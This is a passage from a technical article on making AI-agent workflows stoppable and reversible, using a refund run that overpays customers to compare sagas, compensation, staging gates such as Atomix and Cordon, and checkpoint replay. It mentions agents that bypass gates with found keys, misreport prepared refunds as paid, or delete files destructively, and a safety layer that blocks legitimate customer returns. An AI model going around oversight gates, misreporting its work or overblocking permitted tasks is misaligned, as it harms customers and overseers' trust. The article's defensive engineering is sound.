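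Saving the project in Git before the run protects the files that Git tracks, whichever tool the agent uses to change them. The saved version should also exist on another machine, because an agent with access to the whole folder can delete Git's own data.

### Sagas

A workflow that can't be rolled back needs a compensating action for each step and an order for running those actions. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed such a scheme for databases to avoid long transactions, which hold on to records and delay shorter jobs. The refund run takes about 20 minutes at six seconds per customer, and it could lock customers' records for that whole time if it ran as a single transaction.

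They proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of short transactions that other work can run between. The database system guarantees that either all of them complete or compensating transactions make up for the part that did. A saga with steps $T_1$ to $T_n$ and compensations $C_1$ to $C_n$ therefore ends in one of two ways:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

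Here $j$ is the last step that finished before the stop. The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a workflow opens an account and then pays $50 into it, it has to withdraw the money before closing the account.

The scheme assumes that $j$ is known, so the company has to find out any unknown outcome, such as whether customer 84's refund went through, before it compensates for any step.

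Finishing the remaining steps is often better than undoing the completed ones. Suppose the run stops after it has paid customer 60 but before it writes the database entry. Finishing takes only that entry and one email, while undoing the payment means recovering money that the company owes the customer and will have to pay again. Finishing makes sense whenever the company still wants the result and the remaining steps can succeed. Undoing makes more sense if, for example, the run has booked a flight and a hotel but there is no way to get from one to the other, because retrying can't make the trip useful.

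Once a step without a compensation has run, the workflow can't be fully undone. After the email goes out, for example, the workflow can't return to a state in which the customer doesn't know about the refund. Sending the email last, as the refund run does, keeps a full rollback available for as long as possible.

The size of the saga also affects how much has to be undone. If the company treated all 600 steps as one saga, stopping after customer 83 would trigger 249 compensations and an attempt to recover $9,130, although customers were owed $8,300 of it. Treating each customer as a separate saga of three steps avoids this. The 83 finished sagas stay finished, and the company can deal with the wrong amounts separately.

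### Why is compensation weaker than rollback?

Each step of a saga is visible as soon as it finishes, whereas a database transaction hides its intermediate states until it completes. Other people can therefore act on a saga's step before its compensation runs. A customer may spend the extra $10, and an accountant may include the $110 in a tax report, and the compensation for the refund won't reverse the spending or correct the report.

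A compensation can also fail, for example because the customer's card has expired or the charge times out. Each compensation therefore needs its own log entry and idempotency key, just as the original step did. If $C_2$ fails, the company has to decide whether running $C_1$ would help or make the records disagree further.

Even a successful compensation does not erase the original event. If a workflow refunds $110 instead of $100 and then charges the customer $10 to correct the error, the balance is right, but the customer's bank statement shows both transactions. The customer also has two emails, and the company may have paid fees on both transactions.

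### What should happen to the 83 overpaid refunds?

The company overpaid the 83 customers by $830, sending $9,130 instead of $8,300. Before anyone moves money, the supervisor needs to compare each refund with the amount owed, because the excess may not be evenly spread. Suppose the comparison shows that every customer received $10 too much.

Taking the money back means charging 83 customers \$10 each or asking them to pay it. If a share $p$ of them pays and each request costs $c$ dollars in staff time and fees, the company gains $83(10p - c)$ dollars. If 60% pay, the company collects about \$500 and comes out ahead only if each request costs less than \$6. If one customer had received the whole \$830, a single request could recover it and would clearly be worthwhile.

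**Correcting only the records** takes little work but is easy to get wrong. If an engineer changes every entry from $110 to $100, the database shows $8,300 in refunds while the payment service shows $9,130, and the entries no longer match the customers' emails. To correct the records accurately, the engineer keeps each $110 entry and adds a line recording a $10 overpayment. The books then show what happened, but someone still has to decide whether to collect the overpayments.

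**Accepting the loss** costs $830 and requires nothing from the customers. The company keeps the $110 entries and marks $10 of each as written off. It makes no further payments that could go wrong, and the emails remain true.

| Choice | Money lost | Do the records match the payments? | What the customer experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the money back | Up to $830, plus the cost of asking | Yes, if the company records each repayment | A charge or a request for $10 |
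| Change the entries to $100 | $830 | No | Nothing, until somebody compares the figures |
| Add a line for the overpayment | $830 unless the company collects it | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Accept the loss | $830 | Yes | Nothing |

A person has to choose between recovering the money and writing it off, because either can satisfy the company's consistency rules. The choice depends on information that isn't in the transcript or the database: whether the company may charge these customers, how much it values their goodwill, and who can approve a loss of $830.

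The supervisor could settle all 83 cases with one rule, such as writing off overpayments up to $20 and asking for larger ones back. Ordinary code could then apply the rule to the list, even if the list mixed 80 small errors with three large ones.

### How do agents find the right compensation?

Few agent systems can undo finished steps. Ding and colleagues found that 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer a rollback mechanism, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's own memory, while others compensate for a half-finished workflow or reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Mechanisms that reverse outside effects are even rarer. The count covers research papers, so it doesn't show how many companies have built their own rollback mechanisms. Evidence from everyday use is also thin. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026),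 a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of agent applications in production, and support for practices such as rollback came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, describes software that runs a model's actions and lets a person judge the results afterwards. For each call to an outside service, GoEX looks for a matching undo call in a table. If the table has none, GoEX asks the model to write one, then records whether it worked. This is meant to let the model be wrong at most once for each kind of call. Developers who want a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

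For databases, GoEX offers two ways to undo a step. The model can write a reversing operation, which lets other users keep working but may be wrong. Or GoEX can hold the database transaction open until the person accepts or rejects the result, which guarantees a clean rollback but slows the system down. GoEX can first test a model-written reversal on a small practice database, but the model also invents that database, so it may lack the detail that makes the reversal fail. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits what the agent may access. Patil and colleagues reported no success rates, and even one failed reversal may be unacceptable when the action moves a real customer's money.

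*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of AI agents. In its example of a trip to Germany, the system books two flights, two hotels and a train, and pairs each booking with a cancellation that may carry a fee. It stores every step's inputs, outputs and reasons, and a map of which steps depend on which. If a step fails, the system uses the map to work out what to cancel.

Their experiments used four scheduling problems and did not measure how often cancellations worked, but they do show why the record of finished steps must be kept outside the model. In one problem, a driver named Pat reached the airport at 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat setting off for the airport just after 1:00, as if the earlier drive had never happened. A model that makes this kind of error could skip a compensation or run one for a step that never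 took place. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may track finished steps better.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved most of the recovery into ordinary code. RAC works with existing agent frameworks and handles a failure as follows:

1. It records every tool call in a log, before and after the call runs.
2. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary.
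3. If that doesn't help, it asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If no alternative works, it goes through the log from the latest call to the earliest and runs a compensation for each.
5. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so the model's next step starts from what has happened.

RAC takes each action's compensation from the developer's settings if possible, and otherwise from the tool's own description. For example, the description of a flight-booking tool can name the tool that cancels a flight. If neither source specifies a compensation, RAC uses a model to identify one. RAC also needs the right input for each compensation, such as the booking reference returned by the airline.

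On customer-service tasks for an airline, RAC succeeded in 97% of runs, against 82% for a plain agent. SagaLLM also reached 97%. Differences were larger in three harder tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. In one, a machine broke down temporarily. In another, it broke down permanently. In the third, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Perera and colleagues ran each task three times with two models:

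| System | Successful runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with instructions for recovery | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC clearly helped the weaker model, but with GPT-5.4, an agent given only good instructions did as well as RAC. No system using GPT-5.4 completed the group booking, which is the task closest to what a company needs after a stop. In these runs, RAC relied on a model to find the compensations, and the group booking was not tested with developer-written compensation pairs. The comparison with SagaLLM also needs caution, because its published code did not run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

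Automatic recovery can perform many unnecessary compensations. With its limits removed, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning on the task with the permanent breakdown and performed about 34,000 of them. In the refund run, each one could be a charge to a customer, so a harness needs a limit on compensations as well as on payments.

RAC has three weaknesses that would matter for the refund run. It treats a tool without a known compensation as harmless, so it would skip the 83 emails without a warning. It always rolls back everything, which would mean trying to recover all $9,130. It also normally reacts to errors, but the refunds up to customer 83 caused none. The supervisor would have to start the reversal and limit it to the $10 overpayments. A safer default would be to show the supervisor a list of every action that has no compensation.

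### Checking that a repair makes things no worse

At Knight Capital, an attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed a system around preventing that outcome. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services, using separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo a failed repair. It measures how bad a state $s$ is with a weighted sum:

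$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

$A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service commitments, and $L$ the set of machines out of action. A total outage has infinite severity. The repair agent records the state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the result only if the severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands.

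This lets a repair make things worse temporarily. If moving work off a faulty machine raised the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, STRATUS would keep the repair. If installing a faulty program raised the severity from 15 to 30, STRATUS would undo the installation, returning the severity to 15. Because each attempt either ends no worse than it began or is undone, the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value.

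That guarantee depends on the undo being exact. The undo agent keeps a stack of actions and reverses the latest one first, mechanically restoring the part of the system that each action changed. STRATUS rejects an action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Only one agent may make changes at a time, so an undo can't erase another agent's work.

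Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems in simulated cloud systems, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, each starting from the last failure | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, with an undo before each | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the effects of the failed attempt. The test is small and the model is old, so the size of the gain may differ today. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine. For eight of the 18, it relied on restarting parts of the system, which cleared the artificial faults but might not clear real ones. *AOI* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution, which it says creates risks for safety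 and for long tasks.

A person who stops a repair halfway can use the stack to undo the commands already run. Stopping at severity 18 and doing nothing else would leave the service worse than before the repair. Undoing the commands would return the severity to 12.

The payment service offers no exact undo, so STRATUS's guarantee would not hold for refunds. The company could still apply its rule by counting failed consistency checks before and after a repair. If each refund must match the amount owed, the overpayments fail 83 checks. Changing every entry to $100 would leave those 83 failures and add two more for each customer, because the entry would no longer match the refund or the email. The count would rise from 83 to 249, and the harness would reject the repair. Such a check can catch a bad correction, but it does not measure customers' goodwill.

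### Finding the way back before acting

A company can also look for a compensation before each action instead of after a failure. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this whenever an agent is about to change something. The program searches a human-written list of which tools can reverse which others, and checks it against the current state of the records. It assembles the steps that would undo the action and scores each from 0 to 1.

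An exact reversal scores $w$, the confidence that the list's author assigned to it. A compensation scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ reflects what it fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible action or one with effects outside the system scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

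Suppose the list gives the refund a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, because some customers won't return the money. The refund's score would be $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so POLAR would block the first refund. It would also block every email. A single tool that handles the refund, entry and email would score 0, because the email is its weakest step.

The experiments show the same problem. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model, business and safety method. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher at the airline, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times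 and exchanges 103 times. Customers may have legitimately wanted many of these returns and exchanges.

Even the gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues limited the list to exact reversals. The airline had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, but the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list. Refusing more actions could explain both results. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harm avoided, and POLAR never runs the reversals to check that they work.

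POLAR can ask the user to confirm a low-scoring action instead of refusing it, but its records were too inconsistent to compare the two. For the refund run, asking makes more sense than refusing, because the company owes the money and has to pay it eventually. The lack of an undo is a reason for someone to check the amount before the refund and the email go out.

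## Which actions should be held back, and for how long?

Staging holds back a prepared action, such as a refund, until a later decision to commit or discard it. If the supervisor stops the run before the commit, the harness deletes the prepared work. Nothing needs to be undone, because no customer or colleague has seen or acted on it.

### Shadow copies, outboxes and reservations

The harness can keep a shadow copy of files and other data that the company controls. The agent edits the copy and sees its own changes there, while everyone else still sees the originals. A commit replaces the originals with the edited versions, and a stop deletes the copy.

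Outgoing messages can wait in an outbox. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* describes a version in which a program saves each message in the same database transaction as the change it relates to, and a separate program, the relay, sends it later. For customer 60, the database would store the record entry and the email together or not at all, so a stop could not leave an entry without its email. But stopping the agent does not stop the relay, so the stop button has to pause both. The relay can also crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent, so it needs a way to avoid sending duplicates.

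Some services accept reservations. In Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol*, a service holds a resource until the requester confirms or cancels, and a cancelled resource becomes available again. An agent planning a trip could reserve a flight and a hotel, then confirm them once it had both. A person who stopped the agent before it confirmed would only have to cancel the reservations. This requires services that support reservations, and Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, assume that the designers of each service have built it for the pattern.

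Databases can coordinate more strictly through two-phase commit. A coordinator first has each database prepare its part and guarantee that it can commit. If all of them do, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise, they all discard their parts. After giving the guarantee, a database must keep the affected records locked until it receives the decision, and the records can stay locked if the coordinator crashes. A payment company is unlikely to let its customers lock its records this way, so the refund run has to work without two-phase commit.

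Even a price quote can help an agent avoid a purchase it can't undo. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, putting it €100 over budget, and the flight is not refundable. Getting quotes for both would have revealed the problem before the agent bought anything. Some tasks allow neither a quote nor a reservation. For example, an agent negotiating a price cannot learn the other side's answer without making an offer.

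### How Atomix decides when to release

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine several of these methods in software that sits between an agent and its tools. Atomix groups effects that belong together into a transaction and handles each transaction in four steps:

1. **Execute.** The agent calls its tools as usual. A small program in front of each tool, called an adapter, records what the call reads and what it may change. The adapter also gives the effect a label, which determines whether the tool runs now or later.
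2. **Seal.** When every call has returned, recorded its effect or ended, the harness closes the list of effects. If another effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Check for earlier work.** Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still change the same records.
4. **Commit or abort.** What happens to each effect depends on its label.

| Label | During execution | On commit | On abort |
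|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable, such as an edit to a local file | Atomix stores the edit | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible, such as a hotel reservation | The tool runs at once | Atomix accepts the result as final | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards it |

Stopping the workflow before commit therefore leaves no edits or emails to repair, but any action that ran immediately still needs a compensating action, with all the weaknesses of that approach.

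For the third step, Atomix numbers its transactions in order. A transaction $T$ with number $e(T)$ may commit only if

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T)$$

where $R(T)$ is the set of resources that $T$ reads or may change. The harness raises $\text{frontier}(r)$ to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches $r$ has finished. If transaction 7 is still correcting customer 12's address, a refund to customer 12 in transaction 9 has to wait, but refunds to other customers do not. Atomix also aborts and retries a transaction if something it read has changed since.

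Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents working on the same shop orders, some trying to cancel an order and others to change its address. Locks that covered only single calls let through about five contradictions per run, such as an order that agents had both cancelled and modified. Atomix let through none in 100 runs. A lock on the whole workflow was just as safe but kept agents waiting, even when they were working on different orders.

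### Did the gate hold?

Mohammadi and colleagues then tested whether emails were still sent from work that Atomix should have aborted. They connected a workflow with both reversible and irreversible steps to a real mail or web endpoint and tested five reasons to abort: a tool failed, the agent chose a different plan, the data had changed, a check rejected the result, or time ran out. They ran each method 100 times for each reason.

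| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |

Sagas did badly because a compensating action cannot recall a sent email. Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again, sent invalid emails after tool failures and timeouts. Every method delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where sending was correct, so Atomix did not achieve zero invalid emails by blocking everything.

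Two older methods also scored zero, which suggests that holding the email back matters more than using Atomix. Atomix's advantage over them is that it needs less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks with a log. The researchers implemented all the methods themselves, so commercial products might perform differently. None of the five reasons for aborting was a person pressing stop, although a harness could treat that as one more.

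The benefit for finishing tasks is less clear. In simulated customer service for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. Checkpoint replay completed 16 (53%), a statistical tie, and the six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. A larger test, with 114 attempts per method and fewer faults, also ended in a tie. The pattern of faults matters too. When faults came in bursts, Atomix completed 20 of 30 tasks and an agent with no protection completed 18.

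These tasks used an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Other Atomix tests used Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024). Current models are much stronger and would probably finish more of the tasks. The email result should depend less on the model, because the gate is ordinary code.

### Checking the whole task before release

Holding effects back also lets the harness examine them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to the team's chat. Each step is normal on its own, so a check on each call may approve them all and let the key leak.

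Cordon runs the agent's local edits in a shadow copy and puts its messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the edits, messages, permissions and this history together. In the example, it can trace the chat message back to a log with a secret in it, even if the summary words the secret differently.

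The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to run 45 risky workflows, one for each pairing of nine kinds of existing defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped all 45. The existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five only after the damage, and missed 26.

The comparison was set up in a way that favours Cordon. Its designers chose risks that spread over several steps, the kind Cordon looks for, and tested simplified versions of the other defences. All 45 workflows were also risky, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well. Cordon is unlikely to have scored well that way, because it didn't reduce completion rates in a separate test on ordinary tasks. In one set, 90% of tasks were completed with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and in another, all were completed either way.

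Cordon was also good at discarding unfinished work. The researchers scripted five failures, ran 15 trials and checked whether the task could continue afterwards. The task could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon, and the rollback typically took four milliseconds. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences and failed every time, because Git did not track everything the agent had changed. Git with an added cleanup passed 12 of the 15 trials.

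Approval slowed the work. The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when an approver accepted every request. When the approver rejected the risky requests, the average was 23.6 seconds because Cordon ended the work early.

This kind of check could have caught the faulty cleanup that destroyed a developer's live files, because the staged list would have contained more than seven times as many deletions as the developer wanted.

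### How many refunds should wait together?

For the refund run, the company should hold the refund and the email because it cannot reliably take either back. It should also hold the record entry, even though that is easy to reverse, because an entry made before the refund would show a payment that had not happened. Looking up what a customer is owed changes nothing, so the lookup can run at once.

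Suppose the workflow prepares the work for one customer every six seconds and the harness releases it in batches of 20. When the supervisor stops the run at customer 84, the harness has released the refunds for 80 customers. It discards the prepared work for customers 81 to 83, and customer 84's request never leaves the harness. Every outcome is known, but 80 customers have received $10 too much, a total overpayment of $800 instead of $830.

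Larger batches protect more customers but make them wait longer. The table ignores the time that the release itself takes:

| Customers per batch | Released before the stop | Discarded | Overpaid | Longest wait for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staging | 83, and perhaps the 84th | 0 | $830 or $840 | None |
| 20 | 80 | 3 | $800 | 1.9 minutes |
| 50 | 50 | 33 | $500 | 4.9 minutes |
| 100 | 0 | 83 | $0 | 9.9 minutes |
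| 200 | 0 | 83 | $0 | 19.9 minutes |

Batches of 20 do badly here partly because the stop comes just after a release. If it came at customer 80, the harness would have released 60 customers and could discard 19. If each batch has $b$ customers and each customer takes $t$ seconds to prepare, then on average $(b-1)/2$ finished customers are still waiting when a stop comes at a random moment. The average customer waits $t(b-1)/2$ seconds before release. Each additional customer the company can expect to protect therefore adds $t$ seconds (six here) to the average wait.

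Batches are much more useful if something checks them before release. The first 20 refunds would total $2,200 instead of the expected $2,000. If the harness flagged the difference for the supervisor to review, the company could discard the whole batch before overpaying anyone.

A check on the total needs a fairly large batch, because refunds vary. If individual refunds typically differ from $100 by $30, the average of 20 correct refunds will typically differ from $100 by about $7, so an average of $110 might be due to chance. For 100 refunds, the typical difference is at most $3, and for the whole job, the company already knows that the total should be $20,000. Comparing each refund with the amount owed works for any batch size but requires a reliable record of what the company owes.

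Customers can usually wait 20 minutes for a refund, so the company can reasonably prepare and check all 200 before releasing any. It should release a few first and confirm that they arrived correctly, because some faults appear only at the payment service. Releasing the rest one at a time would take about another 20 minutes. A stop during that time could again interrupt a request in flight, so the harness still needs safe points and idempotency keys.

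Other jobs allow less time because, for example, a hotel may hold a room for only an hour or a quoted price may expire. The facts behind a prepared action can also change while it waits. It is usually best to release the action as soon as the checks are complete, unless later steps could still give a reason to discard the work.

### Wrong and missing labels

A gate holds only the actions that are labeled to be held. In a separate set of 200 trials, Atomix released 17 irreversible effects that a developer had mislabeled. Listing too few of the records that an action touched caused 66 violations of the rules between records, while listing too many caused none, although it can make other work wait unnecessarily. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose the stricter label and the longer list.

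Refunds are easy to label wrongly. Atomix labels money transfers as irreversible, but it has a separate label for payments through services that accept idempotency keys, and it runs those at once. A developer could defend either label for a refund. For an override, the refund needs the stricter one, because an idempotency key only prevents duplicate payments and a mistaken refund would still go through. A refund can also become irreversible when it settles, and *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its system's fixed labels cannot represent that change.

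Tools often lack labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In Trofimov and Novikov's larger census, the share was 26%, but it rises to 47% without one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools in the census and labelled all of them. Descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 9.93% of tools did not match their descriptions. About a quarter of those, or roughly one in 40 of all the tools, had side effects that the description left out.

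A company also cannot rely on tools to ask before they act. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about 90% of destructive MCP tools have no server-side confirmation. Command-line programs often ask, but an agent's harness can prevent anyone from answering. Seven of the eight harnesses examined in *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) close a command's input when no terminal is attached. The study ran 156 commands that normally ask the user something, with their input closed. Twelve acted without the usual confirmation, and another 18 reported success without doing what the user had requested.

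False successes like those 18 can also cause errors when the harness releases held actions. If it marks a refund as released because a command returned success, the customer may receive an email about money that was never sent. The harness should check the payment service for the refund before sending the email.

### Actions that go around the gate or go out in part

Atomix and Cordon can hold only the calls that pass through them. An agent with command-line access could send the email with another program, or call a service directly with a key it had found, as the PocketOS agent did. Cordon reduces this risk by blocking commands from using the network unless a tool declares that it needs access. It either rejects tools whose effects it cannot observe or records that they crossed the boundary. As with the epoch checks, a gateway that holds the only keys would prevent most of these bypasses.

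A gate also cannot guarantee that several irreversible actions are released all together or not at all. Atomix releases them one after another, so the payment service may accept a refund just before the mail provider fails. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software running on top of the tools can prevent this, because a crash can always come between two releases. The tools themselves would have to support a prepare step and a commit step. If a later release keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which actions went out and which did not.

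In the refund run, the harness should retry a failed email and leave the refund alone. Suppose the release of a batch for 20 customers fails during the seventh customer's refund. The first six customers are finished, the seventh's outcome is unknown, and the actions for the other 13 are still in the outbox. Staging doesn't prevent this uncertainty, but it does give the supervisor a complete list of what remains.

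### Planning on a placeholder

When Atomix holds an email, it replies to the agent that the action is queued. The agent needs a reply to continue, but it may then act as if the email had been sent. In the refund run, the agent might tell the supervisor that it had paid 20 customers when it had only prepared their refunds. It might also invent a refund reference number that it needs for the email, because the payment service has not issued one yet.

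Research on delayed results suggests this risk is real. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three tasks at once and told them after each tool call that the result was not yet available. A good agent would switch to another task and come back later. Weaker models often continued with steps that depended on the missing result. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the task sets, but all the models tested are now old.

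Newer models also have trouble. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 200 tasks in which helper agents delivered results late, twice, out of order or only in part. The agents scored between 19 and 45 out of 100 for handling these results. On average, they completed 26.0% of tasks when results arrived one by one and 29.7% when all arrived together. In some runs, the agent acted on an assumption before looking at the evidence. Making three of the agents rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores by only about three points. Neither benchmark used a gate that holds actions back, so neither shows how often an agent would misread Atomix's reply.

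Other systems openly refuse the agent's request. *CoAgent* (2026) describes software that refuses payments and external emails until every agent earlier in the sequence has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. MemTX blocks a refund while the agent's conclusion that the order qualifies is still provisional. It tells the agent why, so the agent can settle the question before trying again. A refusal is harder to mistake for success, but the agent has to make the call again later, and it may forget or change the details.

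The refund run can avoid most of the problem by giving the model less to do after the hold. The model prepares an email with a blank space for the reference number, and the harness fills it in once the payment service has confirmed the refund. If the service rejects the refund, the harness withholds both the entry and the email. The harness's reply to the model should state that the refund is prepared but unpaid, and the supervisor's screen should count customers whose refunds are prepared separately from those who have been paid.

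## How does a paused run resume without repeating work?

A supervisor who only suspects that the refunds are wrong may pause the run on Friday, check the amounts and resume on Monday. The process doing the work may end before then, so the run has to continue from what the harness has saved. If that record is incomplete, some customers may receive a second refund.

Harnesses save a run either by storing checkpoints of its state or by logging each completed step and later replaying the program with the logged results.

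### Saving the state

In LangGraph, an agent framework made by the company LangChain, a programmer divides the workflow into nodes, which are pieces of code that call a model or a tool. Between nodes, LangGraph saves a checkpoint containing the run's data and the name of the next node. If each customer had a node, the checkpoint after customer 83 would contain the conversation with the model, the list of finished customers and a pointer to customer 84.

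LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for when LangGraph saves a run's progress. "sync" saves each checkpoint before the next step starts. "async" saves it while the next step is running, so a crash may lose the latest checkpoint. "exit" saves only when the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person. A Friday pause would be safe under all three. But if someone killed the process at customer 84 under "exit", no progress would be saved, so the restarted run would begin at customer 1 and could pay 83 people again, at a cost of $9,130.

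### Replaying the program

Temporal, the software for long business processes, uses a log that it calls the event history. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains replay with a pizza order. The refund run would go as follows:

1. When the workflow's code asks for a refund, an entry or an email, Temporal logs the request and later its result.
2. The process ends over the weekend.
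3. On Monday, a new process runs the code from its first line with the original input.
4. When the code asks to refund customer 1, Temporal finds that request in the log and returns the saved result without contacting the payment service. It does the same for all 249 completed steps.
5. At customer 84, the log contains no result, so the code's requests go out for real again.

Replay works only if the code makes the same requests in the same order each time. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run, it draws 84 and waits. During replay, it draws 14 and skips the wait, so its next request doesn't match the log and the replay cannot continue.

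A language model causes the same problem, because it may produce a different tool call when it runs again. Treating each model call as a step and saving its output solves this. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends logging every model output and tool response. The model developer Mistral also offers workflow software that replays a log, according to its *Events*.

*LogAct* (2026) argues that this method suits agents badly because it assumes that programmers have defined the steps and written the compensating actions in advance, while an agent chooses each step as it goes. Logging the model's outputs removes the need to define the steps in advance, since replay then reaches the stopping point whatever the model chose. But logging does not supply the compensating actions, so a run that issued refunds, for example, would still have no way to reverse them.

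A company can also combine the two products. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs LangGraph workflows on Temporal, which then takes care of saving their progress.

### The gap between an effect and its record

Neither method can record a refund's result at the instant the payment service issues it. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes a payment but crashes just before reporting it. The history contains no result, so Temporal runs the payment step again. *L3M*'s harness can rebuild an agent's whole session from its log, but *L3M* acknowledges that causing an effect and recording it are still two operations.

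The programmer therefore has to decide what a resumed run does with a step that may have started but has no result. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two settings. By default, the software runs the step again. With the other setting, it confirms that a start marker has been saved before running the step. If a resumed run finds a start marker without a result, it raises an error instead of repeating the step. To keep the step from running twice, the programmer must also turn off automatic retries, because the setting applies to each attempt separately.

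| When the process crashes | Default setting | Start marker, no retries |
|---|---|---|
| After the marker, before the refund | One refund | No refund until someone checks |
| After the refund, before its record | Two refunds, unless the service recognises the repeat | One refund, but someone must check |
| After the record | One refund | One refund |

The start marker prevents the second payment, but somebody still has to find out what happened. Xu (2026) measured both problems in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by interrupting an agent's tool calls. In 200 crashes followed by a replay, simpler set-ups repeated 117 effects, while the full system repeated none. When Xu switched off the part that compares the agent's records with the outside system, the agent still repeated no effects, but the outcome stayed unclear in all 100 cases where the effect had happened before the crash.

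### Do frameworks repeat finished steps?

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks in July 2026, mostly with fixed code in place of a model. A separate ledger counted the effects. Four of the frameworks show how much the behaviour varies:

| Framework | What the documentation promises | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Restoring a checkpoint does not repeat completed work | It repeated a completed step after a crash |
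| LangGraph | Successful nodes do not run again | It kept to this after a pause, but not after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Code before a wait may run again | It ran again |
| pydantic-graph | A run can resume from a saved file | After a crash inside a step, it refused to load the file |

LangGraph repeated completed work even when it had already saved the result. Khan killed the process after each of the five saves in a two-step workflow, and LangGraph repeated work in all four cases where the workflow was unfinished. Newer versions may behave differently.

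CrewAI's duplicate was hard to notice because CrewAI had rebuilt its data from the starting values. Its final count was correct, and the second effect appeared only in the separate ledger. A supervisor who resumed the refund run and checked only the framework's data could miss a double payment.

### A pause inside a LangGraph node

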